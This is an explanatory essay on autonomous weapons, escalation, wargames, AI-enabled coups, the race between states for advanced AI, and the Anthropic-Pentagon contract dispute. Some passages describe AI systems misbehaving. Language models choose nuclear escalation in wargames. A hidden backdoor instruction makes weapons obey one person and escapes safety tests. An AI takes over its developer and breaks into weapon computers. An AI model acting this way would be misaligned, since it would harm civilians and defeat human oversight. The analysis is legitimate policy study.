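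A dispute over Libya shows how long such uncertainty can last. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used weapons including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating troops in 2020, and that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had selected anyone by itself or killed anybody, though many news reports called this the first time a machine had hunted people on its own. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack. The case remains unresolved, but there is now much better evidence of what such weapons can do.

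### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target, so an officer's decision to release a weapon in a certain area for an hour could satisfy it.

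The directive does impose real work on developers. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They have to verify, among other things, that:

- the weapon works in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it;
- it finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator;
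- lawyers have reviewed it;
- someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings or use that could make it fail;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles or drones, or that protect uncrewed vehicles against attacking equipment. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

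The directive requires no senior review for a drone that an operator locks onto a target. If jamming later leads a unit to let the same drone choose its own targets, that change needs specific approval first. This rule directly addresses the drift towards autonomy, but it relies on commanders to recognise that a software change has created a new kind of weapon, and to wait for approval during a war.

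The 2023 version of the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to an explanation Breaking Defense quoted when the Pentagon released it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about which weapons have gone through the process.

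The text may already have changed. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the most recent update, but on 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have issued one without releasing it. Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid revision could put US and allied troops at risk, and asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can control. It also tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which may conflict with the call for rigorous testing because testing is often what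 takes the time.

### Why soldiers hold back

Recognition software can fail when conditions differ from those in its tests. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, says he thinks the problem is worst in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor. But in a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that software compares the image with patterns it has learned, while a soldier also considers the situation and what the child seems to intend.

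Ramos's own experience partly supports the other side. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. People had made the mistake with every advantage available, and Ramos thinks that AI which flagged contradictions in the reports might have prevented it. This is a good argument for software that advises soldiers. Whether software should make the decision itself depends on how often it would make similar mistakes in real streets, and its success over open water is weak evidence of that. Some defence leaders, including the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, expect more data and computing power to close the gap. Ramos doubts this because he thinks the software lacks judgement.

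The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. Officials on six projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, when the enemy starts to adapt. This is more troubling than the identified risks, since finding risks is part of good testing. Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

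Commanders also want forces that do what they expect. A brigade that plans to cross a bridge at dawn cannot use a swarm that might destroy the bridge at midnight because enemy trucks are on it. Once jamming cuts the link, the commander cannot recall the swarm or change its orders. An enemy who learns the target profile can use decoys to draw drones to plywood tanks, or towards something the side that launched them wanted to keep. An unexpected strike could also widen a conflict. Armed forces therefore have a selfish reason to limit where and for how long their weapons can search, even if they care little about the wider danger.

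Officers also have a personal legal reason to want to know what a weapon will hit. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. An officer who does not know what a weapon will hit may be unable to make those judgements properly. After the shooting in 2009, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. An officer who releases a swarm might be held responsible for an attack on a target that no person saw.

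The threat of prosecution may be weaker than it looks. War crimes generally require intent, or in some courts recklessness, so an officer who used an approved weapon carefully might not be guilty if an unforeseeable fault caused it to kill civilians. The state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces, but perhaps no individual would be punished. Even so, officers could face investigations and ruined careers, so they have good reason to ask for evidence that a weapon works before they use it.

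## How autonomous weapons could lead to catastrophe

An armed force can test an autonomous weapon against decoys, bad weather and its own jammers, but not against the enemy's newest autonomous weapons, which the enemy keeps hidden until a war. When the two systems meet, each reacts to behaviour its designers never saw, and a small clash may grow into a large one, as it did between the two fleets in the disputed strait.

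Autonomous weapons could also cause mass harm without any such encounter. One fault could affect every weapon in a fleet at once, or a government could use swarms to kill civilians on a huge scale. A few people could seize a state because they would no longer need soldiers to obey them.

### Escalation at machine speed

Suppose two countries' autonomous weapons respond to each other's attacks, with one reply every ten seconds. Both systems are designed to match the attack before, but in the confusion each overestimates the incoming fire by 20 percent, so every reply is 1.2 times as strong as the last. After five minutes and 30 replies, the attacks are about 240 times as strong as the first one. If good defences and cautious rules instead make each reply 0.8 times as strong as the last, the thirtieth has about a thousandth of the force of the original attack.

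Speed does not decide which of these happens, but it does affect how long leaders have to intervene. Two human headquarters that replied every ten minutes, each time 1.2 times as strongly, would also reach a 240-fold increase, but only after five hours. That is enough time for leaders to telephone each other, learn that the first shot was a mistake and order their forces to stop, whereas after five minutes they may still not know what is happening. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the fear that fast machines could produce "flash wars" in this way.

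The two sides may use different multipliers. If one replies with 1.2 times the force used against it and the other with 0.8 times, force falls by 4 percent over each pair of replies, so the exchange slowly dies out. One cautious side can therefore stop the growth, provided the other is not too aggressive. However, the cautious side may lose more of its forces in the meantime, which might tempt its commanders to raise their multiplier.

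Weapon stocks and distance also limit a real exchange. At a multiplier of 1.2, the attacks over five minutes add up to about 1,400 times the first one. If the first attack was a salvo of ten missiles, the two sides would need about 14,000 in total. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in ten seconds and takes more than five minutes to travel 100 kilometres. A ten-second cycle is realistic for drones and boats that are already close together, or for systems that respond as soon as they detect a launch. So a flash war would probably start as a local fight, and a person or another automatic system would have to bring in more distant forces before it became a large one.

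### Why a war has no trading halt

The term "flash war" comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading sent American share prices into a sudden dive. According to Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*, the investment firm Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm's program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the firm's program sold even faster into a falling market.

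Nobody involved wanted the stock market crash. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a futures market regulator, found no single culprit. Traders were already nervous about Europe's economy, and buyers were scarce. Within minutes, firms that profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption from one market to others. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, on the day.

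At 2:45 pm an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. Some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes because the halt did not cover them. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The halt worked because every order for those contracts went through one exchange, whose rules all the traders had accepted beforehand. Two enemies have no such exchange, so each can pause only its own weapons, and whichever stops first takes the losses if the other carries on. A missile strike also can't be cancelled afterwards. Governments could agree in peacetime to pause after certain incidents, but each would have to trust that the other had really built the pause into its software.

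### What wargames can and cannot predict

No war has yet tested two sides' machines against each other at this speed, so researchers use wargames, in which players act out a crisis. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND, an American research organisation, describes a game of conventional conflict in which the forces had AI and autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. That would make it harder to bring the multiplier below one. But RAND calls the work exploratory, and the machines in such a game behave as people imagine they would.

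More recent experiments have let language models make the decisions. They test a somewhat different danger, because a language model is more likely to advise a president than to steer a drone. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, used models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran an imaginary nation for 14 one-day turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The team ran ten simulations for each combination of five models and three starting situations.

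In the situation with no initial conflict, about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear. Its eight nations took nearly 600 actions in each two-week simulation, so they averaged more than one nuclear action per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none in any of the three situations, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time. Training clearly made a large difference, but none of the five models de-escalated to a statistically significant degree as the simulations went on.

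*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested much newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No player chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

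Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was a mistake. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, twice because of these accidents. In one case GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into a full strategic attack. The two accidents are the experiment's clearest examples of inadvertent escalation, but a random step up the scale led to all-out war only because GPT-5.2 had already chosen something very close to it.

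The games' design may explain much of the aggression. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though Payne notes that the scenarios differed in other ways. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear states in which AI players wrote their own moves and chose their own aims. The players found peaceful ways out, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons in earnest only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. A few runs of each version cannot establish whether the stated goal or the freedom to write moves made the difference. In the simulations that RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes, nuclear use usually stayed limited and decisive victories were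 rare.

Payne's 95 percent therefore does not measure the chance that a leader advised by AI would use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models show how those models behave but little about how people would. They suspect that the models learned their aggression from strategists' published work, which discusses threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data.

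*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts by having both play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary of the results, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But experts in a game do not behave quite like leaders in a crisis either. They risk nothing, and League and Dawson point out that games encourage players to act. The American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear exchange in 1983, which never happened in the real Cold War. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game still helped persuade US policymakers that they could not count on controlling a nuclear war once it began. Role-play by models or people is good for finding ways a crisis could go wrong, but it gives almost no idea of how often that would happen.

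Real drone incidents have mostly escalated less than the war games did. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Other states and armed groups have shot down many drones since then without setting off a wider war. This is good evidence that losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. It is weaker evidence about automated responses, because people decided how to respond and had time to change their minds.

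### False alarms and human doubt

An automatic exchange would be far more dangerous if it involved nuclear weapons, some of which may themselves be autonomous. A separate paper by RAND (2020) describes Status-6, a Russian design for a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross an ocean largely on its own, because communicating under water is difficult. The paper also notes that AI could advise leaders on escalation without being connected to the launchers. It could do so through early-warning systems, which watch for incoming missiles and have been badly wrong before.

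On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a computer was treating data from a test scenario as real. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American displays show incoming missiles again. Officers doubted the displays because the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, but bomber crews had already started their engines. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and reported a false alarm.

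Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have reached Petrov's conclusion. A programmer could easily have written his reasoning into the software as a rule to distrust small attacks, but only by thinking of it beforehand. The same rule would have been useless in 1979, when the screens showed a very large attack. The officers then checked the warning against independent sensors, which software can also do. People were most valuable in these cases because they could look for unanticipated reasons to doubt the warning. Automatic retaliation would have left them no time to find one.

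People also cause accidents. The 1979 alarm apparently began when staff let test data into the live system. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Software that flagged the discrepancy might have saved the passengers. Chatham House suggests that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide, but warns that it could also add false alarms. AI that checks the evidence for contradictions could make nuclear war less likely, even if it would be reckless to let the same AI order a launch.

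### The same fault in every copy

Drones that run the same software may all make the same mistake at once, while soldiers make different mistakes at different times. Suppose an army sends out 10,000 drones on each mission, and each drone has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will attack the wrong target on each mission, and almost never more than 25. If the errors all come from one shared fault, no drones will attack the wrong target on 999 missions out of 1,000, but all 10,000 will on the remaining mission. The average is ten errors per mission in both cases, but only the shared fault creates a tail risk.

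In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An enemy who got into the update system for a fleet of autonomous weapons could deliberately cause a similar failure.

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is the best-documented military example of a weapon kept in use despite a known weakness. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado and killed both of its crew, as FlightGlobal (2004) reported. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The system had mistaken the first aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars and the second for a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that earlier tests had exposed this kind of error. The developers had not fully corrected it, and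 the operators' training did not cover it.

The designers had also prepared the crews for heavier missile attacks than they faced in Iraq. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust its software. That trust made sense against a heavy attack, when there would be no time for second thoughts. But the crews faced only nine ballistic missiles in a month when allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With 60 Patriot units operating, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could be deadly. For an operator deciding whether to trust a warning, the figure that matters is that two of the 11 targets American units fired on were friendly. Comparing those two mistakes with all 41,000 flights makes the system look very reliable.

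Experts disagree about how much automation was to blame. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss, though other safeguards could have prevented it. CNAS (2017) describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also performed very badly, and the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to determine exact causes. The Patriot incidents are therefore stronger evidence that armed forces will use weapons with known flaws than that a single bug can make a whole fleet attack its own side.

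Commanders had time to intervene after the Patriot's errors, which they might not have with a swarm. Eleven days passed between the two Patriot shoot-downs, and after the second, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. A fault that appeared in 10,000 drones on the same night would leave no such interval, though each drone's range and warhead would still limit the damage it could do. An army can reduce the danger further by installing updates on a few units first and by using more than one kind of software. Misidentification has continued since the Patriot's early problems. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, as New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to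 the peril of AI* recalls.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because a small team could launch as many drones as it could afford without having to supervise them. Unlike a nuclear bomb, the drones could leave buildings standing and pick out people by their faces, their uniforms or the district where they live.

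The cost of an attack with autonomous drones is low enough to be worrying. Suppose each drone cost $3,000, about what the Pentagon plans to pay for each of its small drones, and one in ten killed one person. An attacker could then kill 10,000 people for $300 million, which many governments could easily afford. At that rate, killing 100 million people, a little over 1 percent of humanity, would take a billion drones and cost $3 trillion, slightly more than the world's military spending in 2024.

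The second result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each drone cost $300 and half of them killed one person each, the cost of killing 100 million people would fall to $60 billion. Supply would still be a serious obstacle, because the attacker would need 200 million drones, more than 40 times as many as Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Since drones don't copy themselves as viruses do, the death toll from swarms cannot keep growing on its own as a pandemic's can.

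Range is also a problem, because a small battery-powered drone typically flies for about half an hour. Ukraine got around this in June 2025 by hiding 117 drones in lorries, driving them deep into Russia and attacking several air bases. Ukraine said each drone had its own pilot, so an autonomous version would have needed fewer people. But 100,000 drones weighing 2 kilograms each would weigh 200 tonnes without packaging, and an attacker would have to hide them all close to the victims.

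The first attack would probably be the deadliest, because afterwards people would stay indoors and cities would set up nets, guns and interceptor drones. Jamming would help less than it does against piloted drones. These defences may work poorly for people whose own government is attacking them, because the government controls the streets and can keep sending drones for months.

Swarms of autonomous weapons could let a regime commit mass murder with far fewer willing helpers. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and guns murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. Without advanced weapons, the organisers needed many people to take part, by common estimates well over 100,000.

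### Power without soldiers' consent

Seizing a country by force has always required the help of people who might refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite troops refused to storm the parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed after three days. If the plotters had controlled an autonomous force, they would not have had to persuade those troops. Researchers at Forethought call a seizure of power that relies on machines in this way an AI-enabled coup.

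Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1 percent. If autonomous weapons reduce the number of commanders needed to three, the chance rises to 51 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so a few early refusals can bring down a plot, and early obedience can persuade doubters to go along. Even then, a coup that needed fewer commanders would have fewer people who might start the refusals.

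People other than generals could also use autonomous weapons to seize power. A head of government could lawfully procure weapons that obey only the top of the chain of command, and later use them against parliament. A developer or an official with access to the software could add a hidden instruction to obey one person. Safety tests might miss that instruction, as they have failed to detect AI models that were deliberately misaligned.

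Soldiers have stopped coups and massacres by refusing to take part, but this safeguard fails quite often. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership removed him, and other units carried out the massacre. Autonomous weapons would weaken the safeguard further.

For now, the plotters would depend on many people. Technicians have to charge, arm and repair the drones, and any of them could sabotage the plan. Other parts of the armed forces would have conventional weapons and could fight back. A swarm can kill people in a square, but it is poor at searching houses or making arrests, and it can't collect taxes or keep the electricity running. A general strike could therefore defeat a government even if it had won every battle. This would change if AI could also do the work of the technicians, police and civil servants, so the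 danger depends much more on general progress in AI than on any particular weapon.

### How the damage could become global

A faulty fleet or a swarm used for mass killing could kill many thousands of people, and a regime with enough time could kill far more. None of these could threaten humanity as a whole by itself, because each further attack needs more hardware and most of the world would be out of range. The same is true of a war between autonomous fleets that stays conventional, however terrible for the countries involved.

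Nuclear weapons could remove that limit. About 2,100 warheads are on high alert, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could lead to more than five billion deaths, mostly from famine after smoke blocked sunlight. Researchers dispute how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and the estimate depends on it, but a war on that scale would be a global catastrophe even without a famine.

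A clash between autonomous weapons could draw in nuclear forces because some military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A drone that hunts radars might destroy one that also warns of nuclear attack, and the radar's owner might take this as preparation for a nuclear first strike. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Ukraine hit nuclear-capable Russian bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia's leaders knew that the attack was conventional, and they had time to choose a response. They might lack both that knowledge and that time in a fast exchange that had also destroyed their warning systems.

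The other way to a global disaster is through far more capable AI, which could let a small group that had seized one powerful state run it without much human help and then dominate others. The AI itself could also be the danger. Today, an AI system that had taken over its developer would have to deceive or persuade a great many people to get past a government's armed forces, but in a country where software controls the weapons, it might only have to break into the right computers.

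## How rivalry between states raises both risks

A government that fears falling behind a rival has reason to hurry both its AI companies and its armed forces. It may press the companies to shorten safety reviews and let its generals field autonomous weapons before engineers have finished testing them. Each encourages the other, because better AI makes better weapons, and the prospect of better weapons makes a lead in AI look more valuable. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's armed forces want AI so that they can act faster than their adversaries. An American commander who believes this will want faster systems too, even if he doubts their reliability.

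### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

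For example, two teams might have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, with both teams knowing these values. If the stronger team chose a safety of 0.6, its score would be 0.1, and the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. The weaker team would accept the 60 percent chance of disaster because it considers losing just as bad. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, where its rival can't overtake it even with no precautions, and it wins with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

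The table shows the average chance of disaster, using the formulas in the paper.

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 1.5) | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Less enmity (0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more to gain from cutting corners on safety. More teams usually raise it too. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning loses little by making its own victory more dangerous, since it probably won't win anyway. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the winner more likely to be strong enough to take precautions.

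These percentages assume that the winner takes everything, that each gain in safety slows a team by the same amount, and that the teams cannot make an agreement that holds, so they are not forecasts. They also depend heavily on enmity, and an enmity of 1 is hard to defend if the disaster could kill everyone. Most people in the United States and China would presumably prefer the other country's success to human extinction. Safety can also help a team compete, because customers want AI that does what they ask.

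The game fits autonomous weapons less well, because an arms race has no single winner whose level of safety determines the outcome. Either side's faulty weapons could start a war. But the basic pressure is the same, since an army that spends two more years on testing may face a rival that skipped it.

### Attacking before the race is over

A state that expects to lose the race to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work) may use force before the race ends. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has a strong reason to stop the project by force. States would have much less reason to race without that advantage.

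Fear of a capability explosion might be enough to start a war this way, even if the explosion was never going to happen. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a RAND report, describes exercises in which participants advised the US government during an imaginary AI crisis. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Like other wargames, these exercises are better evidence of how people reason than of what a government would do.

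*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking sole dominance in AI. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project. They might begin by secretly degrading its training runs, and go as far as bombing its data centres. Rivals would have reason to do this whether they expected the project to succeed or to run out of control, since either could threaten their survival. If every state understood this, none would gain much by rushing, because MAIM would remove the prize for winning the racing game.

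The threat works only if states can tell when to carry it out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to MAIM by a RAND researcher, objects that intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable and that no obvious threshold would justify an attack. A breakthrough in AI may consist of a few lines of code, and a company could automate most of its research without outsiders noticing. In a hypothetical case, a rival has 1,000 large AI projects, of which 20 are real bids for dominance. If spies flagged 90 percent of the real bids and 5 percent of the harmless projects, they would flag 18 real bids and 49 harmless projects. A state that attacked every flagged project would hit a harmless one 73 percent of the time.

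Even with perfect intelligence, governments would still have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. They might draw the line at a training run of a certain size, or at a model that can break into military networks. Drawing it early would make ordinary commercial research a target, but drawing it late might leave no time to act. The threat may also not be credible, because bombing a data centre in the United States or China means attacking a country with nuclear weapons. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq could not retaliate in kind, and it responded by expanding its nuclear work in secret.

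*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the US-China race as a series of mathematical games. Mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome, which supports the MAIM account of how states would behave. But allowing pre-emptive strikes made matters worse, which counts against relying on threats for stability. Cooperation became possible once the model included dangers to both countries, such as AI that escapes control.

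States could make MAIM's threats easier to manage by giving up secrecy. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, countries make all AI research public and deliberately keep their computing power vulnerable to one another. This would reduce the false alarms, but governments would have to expose research they now consider essential to their security.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes that the United States reduce the fear of falling behind by making its AI industry able to withstand attacks and disruption. Missiles hidden in submarines had a similar effect in the Cold War, since a country that could survive a first strike had less reason to launch early. This approach looks better than MAIM at preventing a war by mistake, but it does little about loss of control because it sets no limit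 on how fast AI develops.

### Anthropic's two limits

Frontier AI also reaches armed forces through ordinary contracts. The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic told the court that the department had insisted in September 2025 that it be allowed "all lawful uses" of the models. The company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company permitted weapons development and offensive cyber operations.

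Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, drawing on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and the company refused on the 26th. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

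Anthropic argues that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. The government replies that the president and the department control the armed forces, and that a private company should have no veto over lawful operations. It also worries that software may refuse an order. The two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The court's majority thought officials could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

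That fear is reasonable, because a crew with 50 seconds to stop a missile can't depend on software that might refuse to fire. But the department could address much of that fear by choosing another model for such systems. Judge Rita Lin in California made a similar point in March, when she temporarily blocked a broader blacklisting. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

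The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *Federal appeals court rejects Anthropic bid to block Pentagon blacklist* (2026). This sounds close to Anthropic's position, but an officer who launches a drone is involved even if the drone later chooses its own target. Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons after review, so a contract permitting every lawful use would probably cover them.

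The courts reached different results under two laws. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in that case covers manipulation by "any person", so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and that the ruling would leave contractors to accept the secretary's terms or risk a security label.

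Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation.

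Neither court decided whether AI is reliable enough to select people as targets. But the Washington ruling means that a developer that insists on limits can now lose military business to one that accepts every lawful use, much as a team in the racing game loses points for safety.

### The case for staying ahead

Rivalry can also lead states to fund protection. In its drone budget, for example, the Pentagon asked for more than three times as much for defences against drones as for collaborative autonomy. Competition between AI companies may similarly improve security and monitoring, because customers don't want systems that hackers can take over.

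A country that slows down alone also takes a risk. RAND's Jim Mitre says in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a moratorium could deal with the danger of a rogue AI but might let China or another country race ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. He also warns that an American crash programme might spur China to race.

Suppose two states are racing to build a very powerful AI. The careful state has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, and a 5 percent risk of causing a disaster if it does. Its careless rival would run a 30 percent risk. The overall risk is then 10 percent. If the careful state adds precautions that reduce its own risk to 2 percent but also reduce its chance of finishing first to 40 percent, the overall risk rises to nearly 19 percent, because the careless state is more likely to finish first.

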